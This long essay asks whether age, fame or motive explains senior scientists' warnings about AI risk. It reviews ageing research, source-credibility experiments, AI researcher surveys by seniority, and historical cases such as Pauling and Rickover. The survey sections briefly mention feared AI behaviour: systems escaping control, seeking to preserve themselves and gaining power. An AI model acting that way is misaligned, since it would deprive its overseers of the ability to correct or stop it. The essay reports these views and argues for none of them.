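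The steep fall after 75 is more worrying, because Hinton was 75 when he began his warnings and Hopfield was 91. But much of the research stops before that age. For example, one of Hartshorne and Germine's online samples included 21,926 people aged 10 to 71, according to Pacific Standard's *At What Age Does Your Brain Peak?*

### Whether older people reason more wisely

Defenders of older scientists can appeal to wisdom, which psychologists have tried to measure. Igor Grossmann and his colleagues asked a representative sample of Americans to read about conflicts between groups and between individuals, and to predict what would happen next. In *Reasoning about social conflicts improves into old age* (2010), they reported that older people considered more points of view, allowed more for compromise and more often recognized the limits of their knowledge, despite having lower fluid intelligence.

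Grossmann, Karasawa and Izumi (2012), in *Aging and Wisdom*, repeated the exercise with 225 people from one county in Michigan and 186 from Tokyo, aged 25 to 75. In one story, residents of a poor Pacific island disagreed about whether to let foreign companies drill for oil. Other material came from letters to an advice columnist. Coders who did not know the participants' ages scored each answer on six features, such as seeing several possible outcomes and looking for a compromise.

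Among the Americans, the correlation between age and the overall score was 0.53 for conflicts between groups and 0.24 for personal ones, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Among the Japanese, both correlations were about zero. Younger Japanese scored higher than younger Americans, perhaps because Japanese children learn early how to keep the peace, while Americans learn through decades of dealing with conflict. If so, the older Americans' advantage came from practice with conflicts, and older scientists would have a similar advantage only on matters they had practised.

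Later research gives even less support to the idea that wisdom comes with age. *Aging and wisdom* (Lim and Yu, 2015) describes later work by Grossmann and Ethan Kross that found no age difference in wise reasoning. Dong, Weststrate and Fournier combined thirty years of research and concluded that wisdom rises almost negligibly with age and declines in old age. Darboh (2023), in *The Ontogenetic Course and Multicomponent Nature of Wise Reasoning*, found a positive effect of age across 52 studies. In her own sample of 344 adults, however, older people rated themselves higher on wisdom than younger people did, but performed no better on a task that required it.

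Researchers disagree partly because they measure different things. *How to measure wisdom* compares four tests whose correlations with age ranged from −0.17 to 0.15. The top quarter of scorers were not older than everyone else on any of the tests. The strongest relationship was a correlation of −0.39 between age and one part of a questionnaire. According to *The Wisdom Researchers and the Elephant*, that part measures the desire to understand.

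A bigger problem for anyone assessing a forecast of catastrophe is that Grossmann's coders scored participants' reasoning about how conflicts would unfold, not the accuracy of their predictions. Someone who confidently predicted the correct outcome could score lower than someone who mentioned five possibilities and favoured none.

Of the features these tests measure, recognizing the limits of one's own knowledge is the closest to calibration, the match between people's confidence and how often they are right. Its correlation with age was only 0.12 for group conflicts and 0.04 for personal ones among the Americans, and about zero among the Japanese. These figures give little support to the idea that age makes people either humbler or overconfident. On actual forecasts, the closest evidence is still Tetlock's finding that experts' years of experience made no difference to their accuracy.

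One theory gives a reason to expect older people to revise their beliefs less often. As Lim and Yu describe it, people who feel they have little time left care less about gathering information and more about what is emotionally meaningful to them. An older scientist like this might ignore a surprising new language model, or might take up a cause because it gave his last years a purpose. The theory fits either behaviour, so a listener can't use it to judge which one Hinton's warning resembles. Lim and Yu also complain that there is little research on how older people make decisions. In an analysis of 129 experiments with one common economic game, 94.7% of the people who decided how to split the money were students and 0.7% were elderly.

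### What an average says about one scientist

Even where ageing has a clear average effect, age is a poor guide to any particular person. Grossmann and colleagues tested speed by having people match patterns of dots, and the correlation with age was −0.45 in the United States and −0.53 in Japan. Age can therefore account for 20 to 28 percent of the differences in speed between people (the square of the correlation). For remembering strings of digits, the share was only 3 percent in the United States and 14 percent in Japan.

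People also decline at very different rates. *Timing of cognitive decline onset and life-course trajectories* pools 14,389 adults from three long-running cohorts and reports wide variation around a falling average. *Cognitive Change Before Old Age (11 to 70) Predicts Cognitive Change* reports that, in a group followed from childhood, the change in test scores between ages 11 and 70 predicted the change between 70 and 82. Changes over shorter periods, such as from an estimated adult peak to 70, did not. So a colleague who thought Hinton as sharp at 70 as in his prime would have learned little about how sharp he would be at 78.

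Listening to his recent arguments is more informative. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 30% of scientists aged 78 have declined enough for it to matter. Those who have declined have a 10% chance of getting through an hour of unscripted technical questions without a serious mistake, and the others have an 80% chance. If a scientist does so, the chance that he has declined falls from 30% to 5%, which makes his age almost irrelevant.

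The calculation depends on how demanding the questions are. Vocabulary and knowledge last longest, so an old scientist may give a fluent interview long after he has begun to struggle with unfamiliar problems, especially if he has given the same answers many times. If a scientist who has declined could get through a friendly interview half the time, a successful interview would lower the chance that he has declined only from 30% to 21%. The best evidence is how he responds to an objection he hasn't heard before. Most of Hinton's audience never see him do this, but other specialists can raise such objections with him.

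These samples also consist mostly of ordinary people. An eminent scientist may start from a much higher level and remain well above average after a considerable decline. But his expertise may have depended on exceptional ability, so a decline could matter even if he stayed above average. Neither possibility justifies judging him by the sample average when his current reasoning is available.

### Speakers who argue against their own interest

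A statement against interest is a claim that would harm the speaker's interests if people believed it. Hinton's defenders treat his warning as one because it casts doubt on the value of his life's work. In the classic 1966 experiment on such statements, Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams had people read arguments by a convicted criminal or a prosecutor for giving the courts more or less power. The criminal had little effect when he argued for weaker courts but was very persuasive when he argued for stronger ones.

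This experiment and the ones that follow measure whether people are persuaded, which can happen whether or not the claim is true. Listeners believed the criminal because they could see no selfish reason for his position. That was a sensible reason to give him some trust, but the lack of an apparent selfish motive gave him no special knowledge of how courts should work.

Someone who publicly changes sides may benefit in the same way. *Conversion Messages and Attitude Change*, by Lyons, Hasell and colleagues, reviews a 1973 experiment by Dutton in which speakers who had abandoned their organization's position seemed more trustworthy and changed more opinions than those who kept to it. In another experiment, by Levine and Valle, audiences rated a reformed alcoholic more favourably than a lifelong teetotaller when each spoke against drinking.

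Lyons and colleagues wanted to know whether audiences trust a convert more or find his arguments better. In 2017 they showed each of 727 American adults one of three videos of Mark Lynas, an environmental activist who had campaigned against genetically modified crops before coming to support them. All three videos came from the same speech, and in each he made the same four claims, including that the crops need less insecticide.

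In one 90-second video, Lynas only made the case for the crops. In another of about the same length, he first stated his old beliefs and called them myths. The third ran for over three minutes and added the story of how he changed his mind after noticing that he relied on science when campaigning about climate change but ignored it when campaigning against the crops.

Viewers of either conversion video rated his arguments 0.28 points stronger, on a scale of 1 to 7, than did viewers of the plain video. Those higher ratings accounted for a shift of about a fifth of a standard deviation towards favouring the crops, a small effect. Explaining why he had changed his mind added nothing. The effect through his credibility was about a fifteenth as large as the effect through the strength of his arguments. Lyons and colleagues report it as no effect, although their margin of error for the longer video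 narrowly excludes zero.

They take this as a sign that a conversion makes people think harder about the arguments. The experiment can't establish that, because the conversion videos also raised and answered the usual objections, which tends to make a message more persuasive whoever delivers it. A fourth video, in which a lifelong supporter answered the same objections, would have separated the two explanations. Viewers also gave their opinion of the crops before they rated the arguments, so some may have rated the arguments highly because they already liked the conclusion. And 54% of those who saw the plain video thought Lynas had changed his mind anyway.

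Lynas also moved from alarm to reassurance, towards the scientific consensus, whereas Hinton moved from reassurance to alarm on a question that divides specialists. Lyons and colleagues warn that a conversion in the other direction might work differently. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that people believe Hinton mainly because they admire him for recanting. Listeners could still make the subtler error of finding an argument stronger because it comes with a story of conversion. They can guard against this by asking whether they would accept Hinton's argument about copied networks from someone who had always believed it.

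How much the speaker matters also depends on the listener. Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, gave students two or six arguments from a likable or an unlikable person. Students who expected to discuss the topic later changed their opinions more after reading six arguments, regardless of how likable the person was. Students with no such expectation were influenced by likability but not by the number of arguments. Most people who come across a short interview about AI are probably in the same position as the second group.

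### One paper under a famous or an unknown name

In *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) tested whether an author's fame affects the judgment of experts in the same field, who should need a famous name less than any other audience. They used a real manuscript by Vernon Smith, who won the 2002 Nobel prize in economics and had about 54,000 citations, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same institute who had 42. The editor of a finance journal invited about 3,300 researchers to review the paper and received 534 reports.

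The main comparison uses the 313 reviewers whose invitation named no author, so none had agreed to review because of a name. They then received the manuscript with Smith's name, Inoua's or neither.

| Name on the manuscript | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision | Accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 65% | 25% | 8% | 2% |
| None | 48% | 28% | 22% | 2% |
| Smith | 23% | 19% | 38% | 21% |

Reviewers who saw Smith's name were also more likely to agree that the data supported the conclusions, which they could have judged from the paper alone. They had no obvious reason to flatter him, because he would not learn who they were.

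A difference of 42 percentage points in rejections is very large for specialists who could read the whole argument. It suggests that they relied on the laureate's name for much more than the parts they couldn't check. Some trust in the name is reasonable, since even specialists can't check everything, and the experiment doesn't show which recommendation the paper deserved.

Other research has found much weaker effects of status. Nielsen, Baker and colleagues (2021), in *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*, asked 4,147 scientists in six disciplines to rate abstracts that appeared to come from more or less prestigious countries and universities, and found only weak evidence of bias. A well-known university probably impresses reviewers less than a Nobel laureate does, and an abstract gives them less to judge. *Does single blind peer review hinder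 newcomers?* compares 71 conferences in computer science, which is closer to Hinton's own field, and reports that newcomers had a smaller share of the papers at conferences where reviewers could see authors' names. The conferences may have differed in other ways, however. Controlled experiments are rare and have reached incompatible conclusions, according to *Metrics and methods in the evaluation of prestige bias in peer review*.

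Huber's result is still a good reason for listeners to correct for personal fame. They should treat a famous author's work as they would if it had no name on it. In the experiment, that would raise the laureate's rejection rate from 23% to 48%. Raising it to the novice's 65% would penalize him for being famous. The same correction would lower the novice's rejection rate to 48%. Listeners therefore have to correct for LeCun's fame as well as Hinton's, and part of the correction is to pay more attention to unknown researchers, whether or not they are worried about AI.

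Smith was writing about finance, which is close to the work that won him the prize. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how much audiences trust a laureate outside his own field, the kind of trust Cantrill complains about in Hinton's case.

### What listeners do when they know the motive

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested whether telling people about an adviser's conflict of interest is enough for them to correct fully for it. Participants guessed the value of a jar of coins with advice from someone who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more when the guess was too high, and only some of the guessers knew this.

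Guessers who knew about the conflict discounted the advice too little. Advisers also exaggerated more after disclosure, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning or because they expected guessers to adjust. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a jar holds $20 and an adviser with a hidden motive says $24. A guesser who trusts the adviser guesses $24 and is wrong by $4. If the motive is disclosed, the adviser might say $30, and a guesser who subtracts $4 for bias guesses $26 and is wrong by $6, so she is less accurate despite being more suspicious.

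It is uncertain whether this happens outside the laboratory. Advisers with a reputation to protect may behave better, and Deck and Tracy's *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, a later experiment with coin jars, concludes that compulsory disclosure can make matters worse and may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. Some other experiments have found that disclosure helps. Cain and Banker (2020) reply in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that it works best in experiments where the adviser is lying more obviously than is realistic. A real adviser with a conflict often believes what he says, so listeners who look for signs of dishonesty find none and relax.

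If Cain and colleagues are right, listeners tend to discount Huang's reassurances too little even when they know he sells chips to AI companies, and Bengio's warnings too little even when they know he has an organization to fund. Hinton's case is less clear, because nobody can say how much he values attention, which makes it hard to correct for that motive.

Listeners who rightly discount a claim because of its source may not keep doing so. *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (Hovland and Weiss, 1951) describes an experiment in which people initially discounted material from sources they considered untrustworthy, but came to accept it over time as they stopped connecting it with its source. A viewer who dismisses a chief executive's estimate of 0 percent on the evening news may partly believe it a month later.

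In later experiments, reported in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) found that people discounted biased advice more adequately when they saw unbiased advice alongside it. On AI risk, it would be hard to find an adviser whom both sides accept as unbiased, but a listener can at least compare speakers with opposing interests and look for where they agree.

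## Whether AI researchers' views of risk vary with seniority

If age, fame or retirement explained the warnings about AI, researchers who are younger, less famous and still working should be much less worried than Hinton. Surveys can test this because they reach thousands of people in the early and middle parts of their careers. Because the answers are anonymous, respondents also have little incentive to seek attention. But surveys can't show whether the worry is justified, because a whole field can make the same mistake.

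### What 2,778 researchers answered in 2023

The largest survey with published comparisons by seniority is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), by the research project AI Impacts. In October 2023, the project surveyed people who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in one journal. It received 2,778 responses, from 15% of the people it reached.

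For one question, respondents assigned probabilities totalling 100% to five long-run outcomes of machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The outcomes ranged from extremely good to extremely bad (the example given was human extinction). Respondents also answered one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

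| Outcome | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run effects | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same, because people cannot control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The means are higher than the medians because a minority gave very high probabilities. Hinton's figure of 10 to 20 percent puts him in the more worried half of the field, but close to its mean. Few respondents can have been near retirement, since the median respondent had worked in their area of AI for only five years.

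Grace and colleagues report that 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. A typical respondent considers extinction possible but doesn't expect it. Of the 671 people who answered a question about other people's concerns, more than half attributed those concerns largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research.

Junior researchers are unlikely to have simply picked up their concern from Hinton and Bengio, because researchers reported similar concern before either man's warning. AI Impacts ran an earlier round of its survey in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT was released. The median answer to the general extinction question was 5% and the mean was 15.7%, almost the same as in 2023, although only 149 people answered it in 2022. On the question about long-run effects, the mean probability given to an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% in 2022 to 9%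 in 2023, the year the warnings appeared.

### Senior and junior opinion compared

In the 2025 journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues compared researchers by citations, by the year they began a PhD and by time in their field.

| Group | Share giving at least 5% to an extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|
| All respondents | 57.8% |
| At least 100 citations | 62.3% |
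| At least 1,000 citations | 59.0% |
| At least 10,000 citations | 56.3% |
| Began a PhD by 2018 | 58.8% |
| Began a PhD by 2013 | 58.5% |
| Began a PhD by 2003 | 54.7% |
| At least 5 years in the field | 54.4% |
| At least 10 years in the field | 51.4% |
| At least 20 years in the field | 48.0% |

Bengio took part in AI Impacts' survey, but the most cited researchers as a group were about as worried about AI as the other participants. Researchers who had spent longer in the field were slightly less worried, whereas critics of Hinton would expect them to be more worried.

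The table may understate that difference because its groups overlap, with people who have 20 years in the field also counted among those with at least five. If half the respondents had at least five years' experience, about 61% of the other half must have given 5% or more, 13 percentage points above the 20-year group. But the 20-year group may be very small. The paper doesn't give group sizes, and if only 25 people had 20 years in the field, the margin of error on their 48% would be about 20 points either way. Grace and colleagues conclude that seniority had little effect.

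A critic could still use the veterans' answers against Hinton by arguing that people who have lived through earlier waves of excitement about AI are harder to alarm. Veterans may also have more at stake in the field's reputation, or more of them may work in branches of AI that language models have not changed. The survey can't separate these explanations, but none of them supports the claim that growing old in the field makes researchers anxious.

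The comparison tests fame better than age, and it hardly tests retirement. The breakdown doesn't include age. People who began a PhD by 2003 would mostly have been in their mid-forties or older, but they could still have been decades younger than 75. AI Impacts also invited only people with recent publications, so it missed retired scientists who no longer publish.

Where people worked made little difference either. The median answer to the extinction questions was 5% in both universities and industry. If employees of AI companies talk about the danger less than professors do, the more likely reason is that they feel less free to speak publicly, since their private estimates are so similar.

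The amount of thought people had given the subject mattered more. Those who had thought about it a lot gave a median of 9%, against 5% for those who had thought about it little. The paper also reports that 71% of the first group and 34% of the second put the chance of an extremely bad outcome above 10%. That can't be right if the median answer to the same question was 5% in both groups, as the paper reports elsewhere, so 9% against 5% is the safer comparison. Grace and colleagues point out that thinking about the danger may make people worry, or worried people may think about it more.

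### The survey published in September 2026

AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 responses, about 10%. It then removed responses from people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580.

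On the general extinction question, the mean rose to 18.3% and the median rose from 5% to 10%. Across all three wordings, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%, which is above Hinton's range.

The doubled median exaggerates the change. People tend to answer these questions with round numbers like 5 and 10. In 2023, 47% of respondents already gave an answer of at least 10%, so the median would jump from 5% to 10% if a few more in every hundred did the same. The mean rose by only about two percentage points. The lower response rate may also have changed the mix of people who answered.

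The results were more than 18 months old when they were published. Portfolio adds that the sample probably contains too few employees of the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts uses to find participants. This gap matters because these employees see the newest systems first and have a great deal of money at stake.

### People who did not answer, and the effect of wording

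In 2023, 57.8% of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more, but 85% of those invited did not respond. The share among everyone invited could therefore be anywhere from 9%, if every non-respondent would have put the chance lower, to 94%, if they all would have put it at 5% or more.

Activists may have been more likely to answer the AI Impacts survey, but they can't have dominated the sample, because only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought a great deal about the social effects of machines smarter than people. AI Impacts also offered $50 for a survey that took about 16 minutes, sent at least four reminders and described the topic vaguely as the future of AI progress. The invitations did link to earlier surveys, though, so anyone curious could have found out what the questions were about. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both support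 work on the dangers of AI, paid for the research. This matters for the same reason that a drug trial's sponsor does, although the published questions and data make it easier for others to check the results.

Grace and colleagues also looked up public information about random samples of respondents and non-respondents. People with at least 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to respond as the average person contacted. Giving those researchers more weight would barely change the result, because the ones who responded gave much the same answers as everyone else. Reweighting wouldn't correct the result if highly cited researchers who didn't respond think differently from those who did, and nobody knows whether they do.

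The wording of a question can matter as much as who answers it. Loss of control is only one way AI might cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more likely than extinction from AI by any route. But the people AI Impacts asked about loss of control gave a mean of 19.4%, compared with 16.2% among those asked about AI causing extinction by any route, and chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large. Naming a cause apparently made the outcome easier to imagine.

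In another experiment that Grace and colleagues cite, college graduates' estimates of the danger from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was asked. They gave much lower numbers when they first saw the odds of other rare events. AI researchers are more used to numbers, but 5% and 16% are still not reliable measurements of the risk. The comparison between senior and junior researchers is more trustworthy than either figure, because both groups answered the same questions.

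The results of other surveys also depended on who was asked and what they were asked. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI specialists gave a median estimate of 3% for human extinction from AI by 2100. "Superforecasters", people with unusually good records on short-range questions, gave 0.38%. In a survey of computational linguists that year, 36% agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as nuclear war. Of 216 computer science professors surveyed in 2023, 72% were optimistic about where AI would end up and 17% were pessimistic. The superforecasters' lower estimate is the critics' best evidence here, but it counts against the estimates of AI specialists of every age.

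### Whether unfamiliarity explains low concern

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written conference papers, and received answers from 111. About two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% on AI safety. He asked how well they knew various technical terms and whether they agreed with nine statements about AI.

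Their opinions fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always turn off a misbehaving system, and that others overstate the risk of catastrophe. The second group saw advanced AI as an agent that might escape control, and expected it to develop drives to preserve itself and gain power. Still, 77% of the whole sample agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

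Field found that the least worried people knew the least about safety research. Of those who knew the term "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. "Instrumental convergence" is the general form of Hinton's argument that control helps with almost any goal, and 63% of the sample had never heard of the term or knew only the name. The correlation between knowing this term and thinking that people overstate the risks was −0.23, so familiarity with it accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that opinion.

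Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not having read the arguments. But people who already worry about AI may choose to study safety, and learn the vocabulary as a result. This is a serious problem because he recruited most of the safety researchers in his sample through an AI safety fellowship.

A few such people can create the pattern. Suppose 15 of 100 ordinary researchers know a safety term. Learning it didn't change their views, so 40% of them think AI is easy to turn off, the same share as among the other 85. Now add ten safety researchers who all know the term and all disagree that AI is easy to turn off. Of the 25 people who know the term, only 24% now think AI is easy to turn off, compared with 40% of those who don't know it.

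Field also ran a small experiment on whether reading the arguments for AI risk makes people worry. He randomly gave participants one of four short readings, of which three were warnings about technology and one was an ordinary news article about AI. Their opinions hardly changed. This is weak evidence that reading the arguments doesn't make people worry, though only 87 people continued past the readings, and a few pages may not be enough to change an expert's mind.

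The most concerned participants in Field's survey knew slightly less about machine-learning engineering, which gives their critics some support too. That criticism can't apply to Hinton or Bengio. Field recorded years of experience but did not compare opinions by experience, so his survey doesn't show whether opinions vary with seniority.

### Whether people predict AI within their own lifetimes

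The Maes-Garreau hypothesis holds that people tend to predict that a technology they long for will arrive just before they expect to die. Someone who hopes that AI will cure ageing, for example, has a reason to want it in time. If the hypothesis is right, a 30-year-old researcher would expect advanced AI in about 50 years and a 70-year-old in about ten, so Hinton's short timescale might reflect his age.

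In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested whether people tend to predict that human-level AI will arrive around the end of their own lives. They collected 95 dated predictions, compared each date with the predictor's life expectancy, and found no such pattern. More than a third of the predictions, however, put human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead, which is soon enough to interest an audience but late enough that few people will remember the prediction if it fails.

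The AI Impacts surveys don't support the hypothesis either. Grace and colleagues found that time in the field had no significant effect on when researchers expected machines to outperform people at every task. That comparison included only 208 people, so it could have missed a modest effect. The trend over time is stronger evidence. Portfolio reports that researchers in the 2016 survey saw an even chance of such machines by 2061, while those in the 2024 survey saw an even chance by 2042. AI Impacts surveyed recently published researchers each time, and there is no reason to think the later group was decades older.

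But the newest predicted dates have moved into the range that Armstrong and Sotala found suspiciously popular. In AI Impacts surveys, researchers expected such machines in 45 years when asked in 2016, in 24 years when asked in 2023 and in 18 years when asked in 2024. This is a reason for caution about predictions from people of any age.

The hypothesis also fits Hinton and Bengio badly. Both had forecast dates so distant that neither was likely to live to see them. They then brought those dates forward within the same few months, when Hinton was 75 and Bengio was 59. The arrival of ChatGPT explains this shared timing much better than approaching death does.

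### What an old person has to lose

A selfish old person has fewer years to lose in a catastrophe than a young one, so he might take the danger less seriously. He also has fewer years to enjoy a world enriched by AI, so he would lose less if governments slowed AI down. But he would gain more than a young person if AI soon led to better treatments for the diseases of old age, because he has less time to wait for them.

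Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a treatment adding 20 years of life will be ready in ten years, or in 20 years if governments slow AI down. A 75-year-old has a 60% chance of living another ten years and a 20% chance of living another 20. The delay lowers his chance of getting the treatment by 40 percentage points and his life expectancy by eight years. A 35-year-old, whose chances are 98% and 95%, loses about seven months.

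Suppose also that slowing down cuts the chance of a fatal catastrophe in ten years' time by five percentage points. If the 35-year-old would have about 60 years left at that point without a catastrophe, the delay gains her about three years on average. The 75-year-old has only a 60% chance of being alive then, and at most 25 years left if he is, so he gains no more than about nine months. If both were purely selfish, the 35-year-old would therefore want to slow down and the 75-year-old would not.

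If Hinton thinks about AI in this way, his warnings go against his interests. If he expects no such treatment in time, he has little selfish reason to prefer either course. Most people also care about what happens to others after they die, which makes age less important. Self-interest should affect what people want governments to do more than how likely they think a disaster is. Veterans in the AI Impacts survey were slightly less worried, but a selfish wish for speed could explain this only if it had also changed their beliefs.

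### Employees with jobs to lose

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories had jobs to lose, and very few of them can have been famous. The AI Impacts surveys probably under-represent such employees. The letter is good evidence that support for caution extends beyond retired professors.

The letter is much weaker evidence about extinction, because it calls for tools to pace AI development, and signatories didn't have to agree on how likely extinction is. Someone who thinks the chance is 1% could sign it, and so could someone who worries only about cyberattacks. The signatories also selected themselves. The 1,100 who signed would be a majority if 2,000 employees had considered signing, but only 2% if 55,000 had. Employees who did not sign may have disagreed, worried about their jobs or never seen the letter.

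How much courage it took to sign the letter depends on the signer's employer. Insider.gr's Greek version of a *Bloomberg* article reports that by September 2026 the head of OpenAI had told staff he was open to slowing down, and the head of Anthropic had publicly called for it. An employee who agrees with the boss risks little by signing, though the letter came two months earlier.

Some people still in mid-career have gone much further than the letter. Insider.gr also reports that a serving leader of one of Anthropic's safety teams publicly put the chance that AI will kill everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the safety researcher Paul Christiano as seeing a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". But people who work on AI safety may have chosen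 the work because they were worried, so their views don't show how common the worry is among their colleagues. An anonymous poll of every employee at one of these companies, using the AI Impacts questions and recording age, would be a much better test.

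## Late-career reversals in other sciences and in early AI

Nobody yet knows whether AI researchers' worry is justified, but the outcomes of some older cases are known. These cases can show that great scientists sometimes lose their judgment and that insiders' warnings sometimes prove right. They can't show how often either happens, because people tend to remember the striking cases.

### Nobel disease

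"Nobel disease" is an informal name for prizewinners' later embrace of unsupported ideas, usually outside their own field. *The Nobel Disease* (Basterfield, Lilienfeld and colleagues, 2020) describes eight science laureates who clung to ideas it calls weird. A laureate who merely wondered whether telepathy might exist would not qualify. The paper counts an idea as weird if it is highly implausible, is rejected by essentially all experts, and rests mostly on anecdotes or uncorroborated evidence.

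Linus Pauling is the standard example. In 1941 he developed a kidney disease, went on a low-protein, salt-free diet and took vitamin supplements. He got better and credited the vitamins, although he had also changed his diet. He later claimed that 1,000 milligrams of vitamin C a day would reduce the incidence of colds by 45 percent, and reportedly took at least 12,000 himself. Studies he published with the Scottish surgeon Ewan Cameron seemed to show that huge doses prolonged the lives of dying cancer patients. But the two men did not match the treated and untreated patients for stage of cancer or how well they could still function, so the treated ones may have lived longer because they were less ill.

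Pauling knew the chemistry of vitamin C, but only trials could show what it does for patients. Other researchers ran those trials, and so addressed his argument rather than him personally. He was not entirely wrong. In a 2013 Cochrane review of the trials on colds, Hemilä and Chalker found that taking vitamin C regularly hardly changed how many colds ordinary people caught but made the colds slightly shorter.

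Luc Montagnier strayed less far from his field. He shared the 2008 Nobel Prize for discovering HIV, and a year later, in a journal he had founded and edited, he claimed that diluted DNA from bacteria and viruses can emit electromagnetic waves. He said he could detect a signal even in solutions too dilute to contain a single molecule of DNA. Louis Ignarro stayed within his field. He shared the 1998 prize for discoveries about nitric oxide in the cardiovascular system, then became a consultant to the supplement company Herbalife and promoted a powder that supposedly raises the body's nitric oxide. His published evidence came from mice. Someone who considered only Ignarro's expertise on nitric oxide would have trusted him and missed his commercial interest and the lack of evidence in humans.

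Basterfield and colleagues suggest several reasons why brilliant people believe such things. Intelligence tests measure how well people think when they try hard, whereas most tests of bias measure how they think in everyday life. A very clever person who is sure of an idea may not bother to check it. The psychologist Robert Sternberg adds that highly intelligent people can come to feel they know everything or can't make mistakes.

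None of these explanations depends on old age. The physicist Brian Josephson, who later promoted research on telepathy, became a follower of the founder of transcendental meditation in the late 1960s, when he was still in his twenties and had not yet won his Nobel Prize. If overconfidence is the cause, listeners should have been as careful with these scientists at 40 as they were later.

### The scientists whom nobody counts

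Basterfield and colleagues briefly mention eight more laureates, bringing the total to 16 out of more than 600 in the sciences. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2020) puts the share at 2.7 percent, which he considers not especially high given how widespread such ideas are in society. The list is incomplete, so the true share may be higher. But nobody has a comparable figure for scientists without a prize, and Basterfield and colleagues do not claim that laureates are more prone to such errors than other scientists.

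Selective reporting could make laureates seem more prone to weird ideas than other scientists, even if they aren't. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 3% of 600 laureates and 3% of 60,000 other scientists hold a weird idea. Journalists report every case among the laureates but one in a hundred among the others. Readers then see 18 stories about laureates and 18 about everyone else. Laureates appear in half the stories, although they make up about 1% of the scientists and are no more likely than the rest to hold a weird idea.

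Scientists without Nobel Prizes also adopt unfounded beliefs. Basterfield and colleagues mention Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin and believed in spiritualism, and Percival Lowell, the astronomer who was convinced he had found artificial canals on Mars. Lists of laureates with such beliefs omit the hundreds who kept to their own research or spoke sensibly about other subjects.

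Egas Moniz hardly belongs on the list, because his 1949 prize was for the lobotomy, so he did not go wrong after winning. The specialists who gave him the prize made the same mistake about the lobotomy.

Hansson also quotes the astronomer Martin Rees, who said that ageing scientists can become administrators, do mediocre work in their old field or enter new fields they do not master. Rees thought the last far too common. He later co-founded a centre at Cambridge that studies existential risk, a subject far outside astronomy, so anyone who applies his remark to Hinton has to apply it to Rees as well.

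### Insiders who warned as they left

Admiral Hyman Rickover created the US Navy's nuclear-powered fleet and directed its reactor programme for more than thirty years. On 28 January 1982, aged 82 and four days from retirement, he gave testimony to a congressional committee that FlaglerLive calls both a farewell and a warning. He said the benefits of nuclear power were not worth the radiation it creates. He called his nuclear ships "a necessary evil" and added, "I would sink them all."

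*Admiral Rickover's Final Testimony to Congress*, a commentary on the pro-nuclear blog Atomic Insights, responds to what Rickover said and leaves his age out of it. It stresses that he was speaking in a "broad, philosophical sense", just after predicting that the human race would eventually wreck itself. That is a fair reading, because he said he wished nobody needed the ships, not that he had been wrong to build them.

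Rickover had some reason to be bitter. The Secretary of the Navy had just told him to leave within months, as he informed the committee. A grudge might explain harsh words about the Navy's management, though he had criticized defence contractors before Congress for years, but it doesn't explain well why he would condemn his own life's work.

Rickover's reasoning was a bigger problem than his motive. He told the committee that radiation had kept the earth lifeless until about two billion years ago, and that nuclear power was bringing back the radiation that nature had removed. Fossils show that life is more than three billion years old. Rickover knew as much about naval reactors as anyone alive, but his expertise did not extend to the history of life, and a listener who checked this claim would have found it false.

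Four American statesmen, aged 68 to 86, gave a more carefully argued warning in the *Wall Street Journal* in January 2007. They were George Shultz and Henry Kissinger, both former secretaries of state, William Perry, a former secretary of defense, and Sam Nunn, a former senator who had specialized in defense. They wrote that nuclear deterrence had been essential during the Cold War but was becoming more dangerous and less effective, because terrorists cannot be deterred in the same way and new nuclear states lack the safeguards that Washington and Moscow had developed over decades. They called for a world without nuclear weapons and listed steps toward it, such as increasing warning times and ending the production of bomb material.

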